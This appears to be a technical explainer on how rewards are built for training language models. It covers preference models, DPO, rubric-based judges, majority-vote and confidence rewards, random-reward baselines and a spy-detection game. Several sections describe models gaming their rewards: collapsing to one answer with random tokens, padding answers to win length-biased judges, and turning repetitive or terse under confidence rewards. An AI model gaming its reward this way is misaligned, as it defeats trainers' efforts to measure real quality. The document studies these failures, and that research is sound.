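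The preference model's loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a poem that scores 7 is not necessarily better than a medical answer that scores 5. GRPO can still use these scores because it compares responses to one prompt at a time. When people disagree about two responses, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds that they choose the first. If 70% choose the first response, that gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. It could reflect a slight improvement that most readers noticed, or a large difference in style that divided them 70 to 30.

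Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. The best policy under the KL objective multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the reward must equal $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from another's. The loss becomes

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

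and training on it directly makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Neither method needs anyone to say why a response won. Neither needs the choices to come from people, either.

### Principles in place of annotators

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model makes such choices by consulting written principles. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure. A language model gives feedback on responses and refines them, developers train a reward model on the resulting data, and this fixed reward model then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The paper also mentions a 2023 comparison in which the approach performed about as well as training on human feedback.

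The principles are general, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats them as a prior, a statement of what matters made before anyone has seen the prompt, and points out that the method assumes the same principles will work across prompts. "Avoid harm" gives clear guidance about a request for a bomb recipe, but much less about how much of a drug to prescribe when both too much and too little would hurt the patient. The model applying the principle has to choose the dose using what it already knows.

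### A model that grades its own answers

Constitutional AI freezes the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, so they used one model as both.

They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The grading examples came from a collection in which people had ranked several answers to the same question. An earlier version of the model wrote scores and justifications for these answers, and the researchers kept the ones whose scores matched the human ranking. The resulting model, $M_1$, had not yet learned from any reward of its own. It then entered a loop:

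1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the original ones.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times on a five-point scale, and the average becomes the response's score. The scale adds a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the next model on the pairs.

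The first pass produced 3,964 pairs and the model $M_2$, and the second produced 6,942 pairs and $M_3$. The researchers tested all three models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings when judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $M_1$ | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
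| $M_2$ | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| $M_3$ | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the responses also became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed, since evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and ranked the models in the same order. This supports the result, although people can also favour longer answers. Win rates did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning.

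Most of the judge's improvement in the last column of the table came from training on grading examples selected with the help of human rankings. Before that training, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added 3.0. The wording of the scale had a larger effect. When the researchers gave the model without grading examples a different five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, its agreement was only 26.6%, presumably because many responses tied. Although the loop generated its own rewards, another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each training run.

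### A checklist for each prompt

A five-point scale for every kind of request cannot mention the facts that make a particular answer right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, did the same for about 20,000 science questions. Each had a reference answer to work from. A rubric contains criteria $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. If the judge decides that response $y$ meets criterion $j$, then $c_j(x,y)$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

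$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

One of their medical prompts concerns a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a measure of the amount of a dissolved substance) to correct the acidity fully. The reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting it too fast is risky.

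Four of the rubric's seven criteria show how the sum works. Recommending about 150 mEq is essential (weight 1.0), explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first is important (0.7), and interpreting the patient's blood values as severe acidosis is optional (0.3). The fourth criterion is a "pitfall" (0.9), which a response passes by warning about overcorrection. The published rubric words the pitfall as a fault and gives it a negative weight. The wording and the sign have to match, because a judge that ticked the original wording at +0.9 would reward leaving the warning out.

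Suppose the policy writes four responses, with these results:

| Response | Right dose (1.0) | Explanation (0.7) | Blood values (0.3) | Warning (0.9) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.90 | +1.32 |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.66 | +0.52 |
| C | yes | no | no | no | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0.10 | −1.32 |

Response B explains everything well but recommends all 780 mEq, while response C gives only the right dose. Training makes B more likely and C less likely. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, a response missing an essential fact is invalid, but a weighted sum lets other criteria make up for the missing fact. The full rubric would make the problem worse, because B would score 0.81 if it met all the other criteria, while C would score 0.19 for the dose alone. Setting the reward to zero whenever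 a response fails an essential criterion would prevent this, but it would also leave the policy with no signal when every response in a group fails.

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This holistic judge could give B a 2 because the wrong dose makes the rest irrelevant. It could also rate B higher because of its careful explanation, and readers could not tell from the rating alone which criteria it had counted.

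The holistic version did better overall. In work presented at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using rubric-based rewards and compared it with one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings given without a rubric. They report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly, although physicians wrote the criteria it applied in the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because that test has an answer key.

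Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using 1-to-10 ratings throughout.

| Training judge | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer, but the judge did not. A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by twelve. Rubrics written by people gave a score of 34.8%, about the same as the best machine-written ones. A rubric can help even when a weak model writes it. In a similar run, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and the trained policy scored 31.9%.

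The choice of criteria seems to matter more than their weights. Training on the full rubric gave 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered this to 34.9%, while removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others raised it to 38.8%. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

### One criterion at a time

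A single number for a whole rubric gives the policy little indication of which criterion earned it. Motwani and colleagues therefore introduce criteria gradually and use comparisons instead of ratings. Their judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares every pair in a group of $G$ stories on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on criterion $m$ is the share of the other stories that it beats:

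$$R^{(m)}(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j \text{ on criterion } m\,\big].$$

Training starts with one criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asked. A new one joins every 100 steps until there are 13, with originality last. The newest has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. At step 250, character depth counts for 1/2, and prompt alignment and plot coherence for 1/4 each. In a group of eight, a story that beats six others on character, three on prompt alignment and four on plot earns

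$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac37 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac47 \approx 0.68.$$

By the last stage, the weight of plot coherence has fallen to 1/24.

Motwani and colleagues give a statistical reason to judge each criterion separately. If an overall verdict weighs $K$ criteria equally, a difference on one criterion moves it only $1/K$ as much as it would move a verdict on that criterion alone. When the two stories are otherwise close, the overall verdict carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about the difference, or 1/169 for 13 criteria. The calculation assumes the judge is equally noisy in both cases. Separate judgements also require more comparisons. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so judging 13 criteria separately takes 364 comparisons per prompt instead of 28.

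Win rates within a group always average one half, so a policy cannot raise its average reward as it could with a judge's ratings. Trainers therefore cannot use the average reward to track progress and have to measure it separately.

The interval of 100 steps came from an experiment in which the researchers trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before overall quality starts to fall.

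The trained model's 70.5% win rate with human readers comes from three annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They showed no significant preference for longer stories. The trained model's win rate was lowest on coherence, at 61.5%. Its 73.9% win rate comes from FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories. On the same test, a model trained on the whole rubric from the start, with ratings instead of comparisons, won 57.5% of its comparisons with the starting model. The researchers also report that the trained model's gain in Elo rating was 3.5 times as large as that model's, but this is not additional evidence because the gain is calculated from the win rate. With two models, a win rate of $p$ gives an Elo gain of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 181 and 52 points here.

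They removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Criteria | Reward | Win rate on FictionBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All from the start | Ratings | 57.5% |
| All from the start, some dropped at random | Ratings | 65.7% |
| All from the start | Comparisons | 69.6% |
| Added gradually | Ratings | 55.7% |
| Added gradually, all weighted equally | Comparisons | 72.1% |
| Added gradually, newest weighted at half | Comparisons | 73.9% |

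Most of the improvement comes from the comparisons. Gradually adding criteria gained another four points when the reward used comparisons and none when it used ratings. In each evaluation run, GPT-5.2 judges only 40 pairs of stories, seven times each. Repeated judgments make each verdict steadier but add no new stories, so a win rate near 70% from a single run has a standard error of about seven points. Three random orders of the criteria gave 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the planned progression from basic competence to style brought no visible benefit.

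The better evidence for the curriculum is that the model kept improving for longer. With a static rubric and ratings, progress stalled within a few hundred steps, and the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell to 73% of its starting value. With the full method, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps and kept 93% of its entropy. The method also worked better with larger models. The trained model's win rate against its starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

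The researchers then applied the method to health questions. They wrote 13 new criteria, drawing partly on HealthBench's rubrics, and trained the original model, not the one trained on stories, on health conversations with a new criterion every 50 steps. The HealthBench score improved by 14.60%, compared with 8.26% for a static rubric and 13.52% for rubrics specific to each prompt. The method worked in a second field, but the experiment does not test whether a model that has learned to write better stories also gives better medical advice.

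Here the gradual introduction of criteria accounted for most of the improvement. It still achieved 13.40% when the judge rated answers instead of comparing them. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can rate a health answer on its own because the criteria are concrete, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects. The clarity of a plot is easier to judge by comparing the story with another.

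### What each source leaves unstated

Suppose a good answer to the bicarbonate question should also tell the doctor to repeat the blood test before giving more, but none of the rubric's seven criteria mentions this. Under the weighted sum, a response gets no points for this advice, however competent the judge is. A holistic judge might give some credit for it, but only by going beyond the rubric.

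A preference reward model would learn to reward the advice if people had often chosen answers that contained it. If they had not, or had overlooked it, nobody could find the omission by reading the model. A constitution covers the advice under "avoid harm", and the five-point scale covers it under expertise, but both rely on the judge recognising that a repeat test matters. Written criteria have an advantage even when incomplete, because a doctor can read the rubric and notice what is missing. In this case a general list would have done better than the specific one, because the 13 health criteria used by Motwani and colleagues include follow-up and monitoring.

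When experts disagree, a preference reward model averages their judgements, while a rubric adopts the judgement of whoever wrote the reference answer. A criterion that requires "about 150 mEq" doesn't show that another competent doctor might have chosen differently. Shan and Shao note that rubrics for individual prompts depend on the reliability of both the model that writes them and the model that applies them.

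### Rubrics rewritten during training

Trainers can look for missing criteria in the policy's own responses. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

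The method starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At every training step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from either the starting model or the previous step's policy. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which count towards the reward alongside the original ones.

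Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric adjusts them. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\|w_I\|_1,$$

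where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total size of the weights on the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that people care about, with the right weight, tightens the bound. The theorem does not cover a criterion that people do not care about, and adding one of those can push training further from the target. It also assumes that a single true set of weights exists, which is doubtful for a contested standard.

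They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.0% before training, 46.4% after training on the human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. Drawing the added criteria from single responses instead of pairs gave 48.1%, so the comparisons helped. But when AlpacaEval corrects for response length, the win rates are 28.2% before training, 28.0% with the human-written rubrics alone and 30.4% with the added criteria. The correction reduces the gain over the starting model from 25 points to about two. Yuan and colleagues did not report length-corrected win rates for their own model, whose responses more than doubled in length. On GPQA-Diamond, where length should matter less, accuracy rose from 36.2% with human-written rubrics to 38.1% with the added criteria.

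*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to "deep research", in which a model searches the web and writes a long answer with citations. Before training, a model runs a search on each question and writes an initial rubric from the results. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a prompt, along with the material retrieved for each. It then writes positive criteria for strengths and newly discovered facts, and negative criteria for common faults, such as copying passages word for word so that the citations look accurate. The rubric writer therefore has information that the policy lacked when it wrote any one response, which widens the generation-verification gap.

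New criteria would soon pile up, so the system prunes them. It drops any added criterion on which all the responses score the same, then keeps those on which the scores vary most. The initial criteria stay throughout. Dropping a criterion that every response meets has no immediate effect on the GRPO advantages, but it removes the penalty if the policy later stops meeting that criterion, at least until the rubric writer detects the fault again. Scores can also vary because the judge applies a vague criterion inconsistently, so the pruning rule may keep vague criteria along with informative ones.

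Searching before writing the rubrics helped slightly. In a 500-step test, rubrics based on a search raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from memory and 54.8 for one general rubric. In longer runs, rewriting the rubrics raised scores by up to two points over using only the initial rubrics, and the difference grew as training went on. A higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark scores.

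In the main runs, OpenAI models wrote and applied the rubrics. Shao and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from, in both roles. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 under the OpenAI models, so the method does not require a stronger judge. But before reinforcement learning, the policy had trained on 16,000 examples of research written by GPT-5, a stronger model, which raised its average from 31.9 to 53.9. The full run of reinforcement learning with the OpenAI judges then raised it to 65.6.

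## Rewards built without a judge

Preference models, rubrics and self-grading all base the reward on a judgement of quality. Some methods try to avoid such judgements, either by rewarding a property of the model's own answers, such as how often its samples agree or how confident it is, or by turning an open-ended task into a game whose outcome a program can check.

### Rewarding agreement

When a model solves a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used that answer in place of an answer key. For each problem the model writes several solutions, a program reads off their final answers, and each solution $y$ earns

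$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(y) = a_{\text{maj}}\big],$$

where $a_{\text{maj}}$ is the most common answer. The model votes again at every training step, so the key changes as the model does.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, on 16 problems per step with 32 solutions to each. They did a separate run on each of three collections of training problems and tested the resulting models on competition problems from other sources. In all three runs, the self-trained model's peak accuracy was about twice the starting model's. With two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. With the hardest, a set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of that model's final performance.

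The vote is more reliable on some problems than on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered each problem 64 times. Frequent answers were generally right and rare ones were mostly wrong, but the accuracy of those in between varied widely.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 36, and the model's eight solutions give 42 five times, 36 twice and 12 once. The table compares the GRPO advantages under the vote with those under a true answer key.

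| Answer | Solutions | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the true key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 36 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 12 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote pushes the model away from the right answer as hard as from the stray 12. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and an update reaches the optimum of the KL objective, its new probability is

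$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, three such rounds raise the answer 42 from 63% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%, while 36 falls from 25% to 12%, 5% and 2%. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. This is again sharpening, applied to final answers instead of whole responses. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for high-probability solutions, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

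This calculation treats each problem separately, but normal training adds up the updates from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's response to a problem came from that problem's own update. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many other wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

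Random mistakes in the reward shrink the average update without changing its direction. If a true reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its average becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so flipping 30% of the rewards shrinks the average update to 40% of its size. Wilson and colleagues compared this with mistakes that follow a rule. They flipped the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, then estimated how closely the resulting update's direction matched that of the update from true answers. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite, though sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1.

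| Reward | Solutions scored wrongly | Agreement with the true-answer update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The mistakes in the majority votes behaved like random ones, which helps explain how training on votes can correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way for 20 steps and tested it on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer had been wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

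Training on true answers still improved the model more than training on votes. On a set of 500 problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of majority voting over 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to reach in one attempt an answer that it could already have found by voting.

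### The collapse

On DAPO, the performance of Shafayat and colleagues' self-trained model peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As its accuracy on the test problems dropped, its reward jumped and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. By the end, it produced nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer for almost every problem.

A model that answers 42 to every problem maximises the training objective, because its votes are unanimous and it always earns a reward of 1. Training would not then change the model, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. The finding that mistaken votes cancel out does not rule out this failure. A larger batch cannot average away an error that the model makes on every problem, and the 20-step runs were too short for such a habit to develop.

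The collapse happens in more than one model. He et al. tuned the training settings for five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable setting they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training early. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so true answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to find the right moment.
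- They collected all the votes from the starting model before training began. The model could no longer change its own answer key, and it trained stably to a similar accuracy.
- They kept only the third of the problems on which the starting model agreed with itself most. This delayed the collapse and gave results comparable to training on true answers to the whole set.

The evidence on frozen votes is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but supplied far less of the useful update. However, they measured individual updates in a different model, so frozen votes may slow learning and still be the better choice for a long run.

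Very small training sets also seem safe. On 30 competition problems, the model settled on one answer to each and then stopped changing, because unanimous votes left it nothing to learn from. With thousands of new problems, it could gain more reward from a habit that produced agreement on all of them.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs several answers to compare, but a model's confidence can be computed from a single response. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty":

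$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero when the model's predictions match $U$, and grows as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. Developers could apply it to a story as easily as to a calculation, but the formula includes no measure of whether the text is correct or good.

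Rewarding other measures of confidence causes different failures. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of a whole response made answers extremely short, because short texts are more probable. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Rewarding self-certainty led to slower degradation, but self-certainty can also diverge from accuracy. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which mean self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last one, while the answer was wrong.

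Confidence rewards also produce errors that do not cancel out, because they favour confident solutions on every problem. On the same scale as before, Wilson and colleagues measured Intuitor's agreement with the true-answer update at 0.90. Removing the effect of length raised it to 0.97, but agreement for the length-controlled version was only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models trained to follow instructions.

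### Would a random reward have done as well?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the self-training experiment, on rewards that should have taught it nothing. One reward was decided by a coin toss. Another was given for matching one of the model's own wrong answers. They measured the gain in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

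| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer as the key | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The majority vote did almost as well as true answers, but it beat the coin toss by less than six points. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a reward contained useful information, at least for this model. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse on rewards of this kind.

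The explanation in *Spurious Rewards* starts from GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a token with probability 0.9 is never clipped as it rises, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, and under this rule they leave common habits slightly stronger. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing code without running it, and Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards increased the share of responses that did this from 65% to over 90%.

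*Checking the Checkers* describes two competing explanations. The model may have seen the test problems before, since given 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Or a strong model may improve under almost any training, since some models outside the Qwen family gain too and the clipping effect looks too small to matter. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes part of the gap to a test prompt format that did not suit the untrained model, which may have made the starting scores too low. The studies used different prompts and settings, so the question remains open.

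Under any of these explanations, the improvement came from something the model could already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random-reward training to measure such dormant ability.

This weakens the early results of self-training but does not overturn them. Gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model, which Shafayat and colleagues also used in their tests. The comparison of update directions also holds for Llama models, where the update from a random reward did not agree at all with the update from true answers. But any claim that a judge-free reward works on a Qwen model needs a comparison run with random rewards.

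### Models that mark each other's answers

If self-training fails because a model marks its own work, another model could do the marking. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models side by side on the same problems, without giving them the correct answers. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the other model's majority answer. The two models came from different families and shared no parameters, and one of them received a reworded version of each question. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, code and science.

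| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Other model's vote | True answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Where training on another model's votes beat training on true answers, the margins were too small to show that the votes are better than an answer key. The evidence that they make training more stable than a model's own votes is stronger. In long runs, models trained on their own votes collapsed, and at the end of training the two larger models were about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 with each other's votes than with their own.

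This is probably because different models make different mistakes. Before training, when the two models came from different families, exactly one was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model. Across twelve runs, the pairs that disagreed more at the end of training also gained more over self-training.

Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a question has one right and one wrong answer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be two models' starting probabilities of answering correctly. Trained alone, each model converges to whichever answer it was initially more likely to give. Trained together, both converge to the right answer if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and to the wrong one if $p_A + p_B < 1$. For example, a model that starts at 0.3 converges to the right answer if it is trained with one that starts at 0.8.

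The theorem also implies that exchanging votes can do harm. A model that starts with a 0.6 probability of being right would have become right on its own, but a partner at 0.3 pulls it towards the wrong answer. If the starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, average accuracy would be the same with or without a partner. Exchanging votes helps when the models are right more often than not and make mistakes on different questions. It cannot remove a misconception that both models picked up from similar training text.

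All these votes also depend on answers that a program can match, so they don't work for stories, since no two good ones are the same. This is one reason for the concentration on checkable tasks that the survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found in this kind of research.

### A game with a known answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, looked for something checkable in open-ended work. Their method, SpyRL, adapts a party game in which players try to find the person who has different information. Each round has five players, all of them copies of the model:

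1. The program picks one player at random to be the spy and hides part of the spy's input, for example 20% of a report.
2. All five do the task, such as summarising the report.
3. The players read one another's work and vote on who the spy was.
4. Voters earn 1 for naming the spy, which the program can check because it made the choice.
5. The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they received.

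Let $m_u$ be the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for ordinary player $j$, and $\bar m$ the average over the four ordinary players. The writers earn

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m).$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the contest between the spy and the others (it is not the KL coefficient), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drawing more suspicion than other ordinary players. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and two ordinary players get one each. The spy earns −2.5, the ordinary players with one vote earn 0.125 each, and the two players without votes earn 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero. Training then subtracts from each reward what a player in the same role usually earns, so that it doesn't punish the model merely for being the spy. Without this step, a 4-billion-parameter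 model ended up worse at mathematics than before training.

The full method alternates between training the writing and training the voting. When Wang and colleagues trained only the writing, accuracy on MATH-500 stalled at 72.3%, compared with 79.5% for the full method. Training both at once reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 53.1%, apparently because poor votes and poor writing made each other worse.

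They trained separate models for summarising, story writing and mathematics. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were strong in all three:

- **Summaries.** GPT-4o, the reference judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 73.9% of comparisons, averaged over five datasets. On government reports, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary rose from 30.2 to 36.7.
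- **Stories.** Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. They placed the trained model's story above the starting model's for 80% of the prompts in one collection and 85% in the other. Each prompt had only one rater, so the study cannot show how far readers agreed.
- **Mathematics.** In this game the players wrote and solved a problem based on a partly hidden text. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 84.5% to 93.4%.

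On stories, the method also performed nearly as well as training with a rubric and GPT-4o as the judge. Its model won 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons with the rubric-trained model on the two collections. GPT-4o also graded these comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on its judgements.

Wang and colleagues then tested each model on tasks it had not trained for. GPT-4o preferred the summarising model's stories to the starting model's in 59.1% of comparisons, with the largest gain in coherence. The story model's summaries won between 51.8% and 56.1% of comparisons on the five summary datasets. The starting model scores between 50.9% and 52.4% against itself on the same test, and only two datasets show a gain of more than two points over that baseline, though Wang and colleagues count all five as positive transfer. The mathematics model became worse at both kinds of writing, winning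 only 40.9% of story comparisons. Skill in organising a text probably carried over, since summaries and stories both need it.

### What suspicion measures

Only the voters' rewards are verifiable, because a program can check who the spy was but not whether a writer deserved suspicion. Wang and colleagues describe the rewards as verifiable, but a comment in their pseudocode calls the writers' rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". The method therefore assumes that worse writing attracts more votes.

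They tested this in 100 games each for stories and summaries, and players with more votes had lower-quality work according to GPT-4o. But this comparison includes the spies, who had less to work with and whom the voters were trying to find, so the spies alone could produce the pattern. A stricter test would compare votes and quality among only the ordinary players.

Here is a case where the assumption fails. The prompt is "A lighthouse keeper receives a letter in her own handwriting", and the spy's copy lacks the last four words. Players A, B and C write competent stories in which the keeper opens the letter and recognises the writing. Player D writes the best story of the five, about the postman who has carried such letters for years, and the keeper appears only in the final line. The spy writes a conventional story about a keeper and a letter. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both 1, the votes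 might lead to these rewards:

| Player | Votes | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| D (best story) | 3 | −2 |
| Spy | 1 | 0 |

The voters have misjudged D, and their own training will discourage that mistake. But they could correct it by looking for explicit mentions of the handwriting, and writers would then learn to put every detail of the prompt in the first paragraph. Voters would find the spy more often and ordinary players would earn more, but the stories would get worse. The game also can't penalise a fault that all five players share, such as overusing the same stock ending, because a shared fault doesn't help anyone identify the spy.

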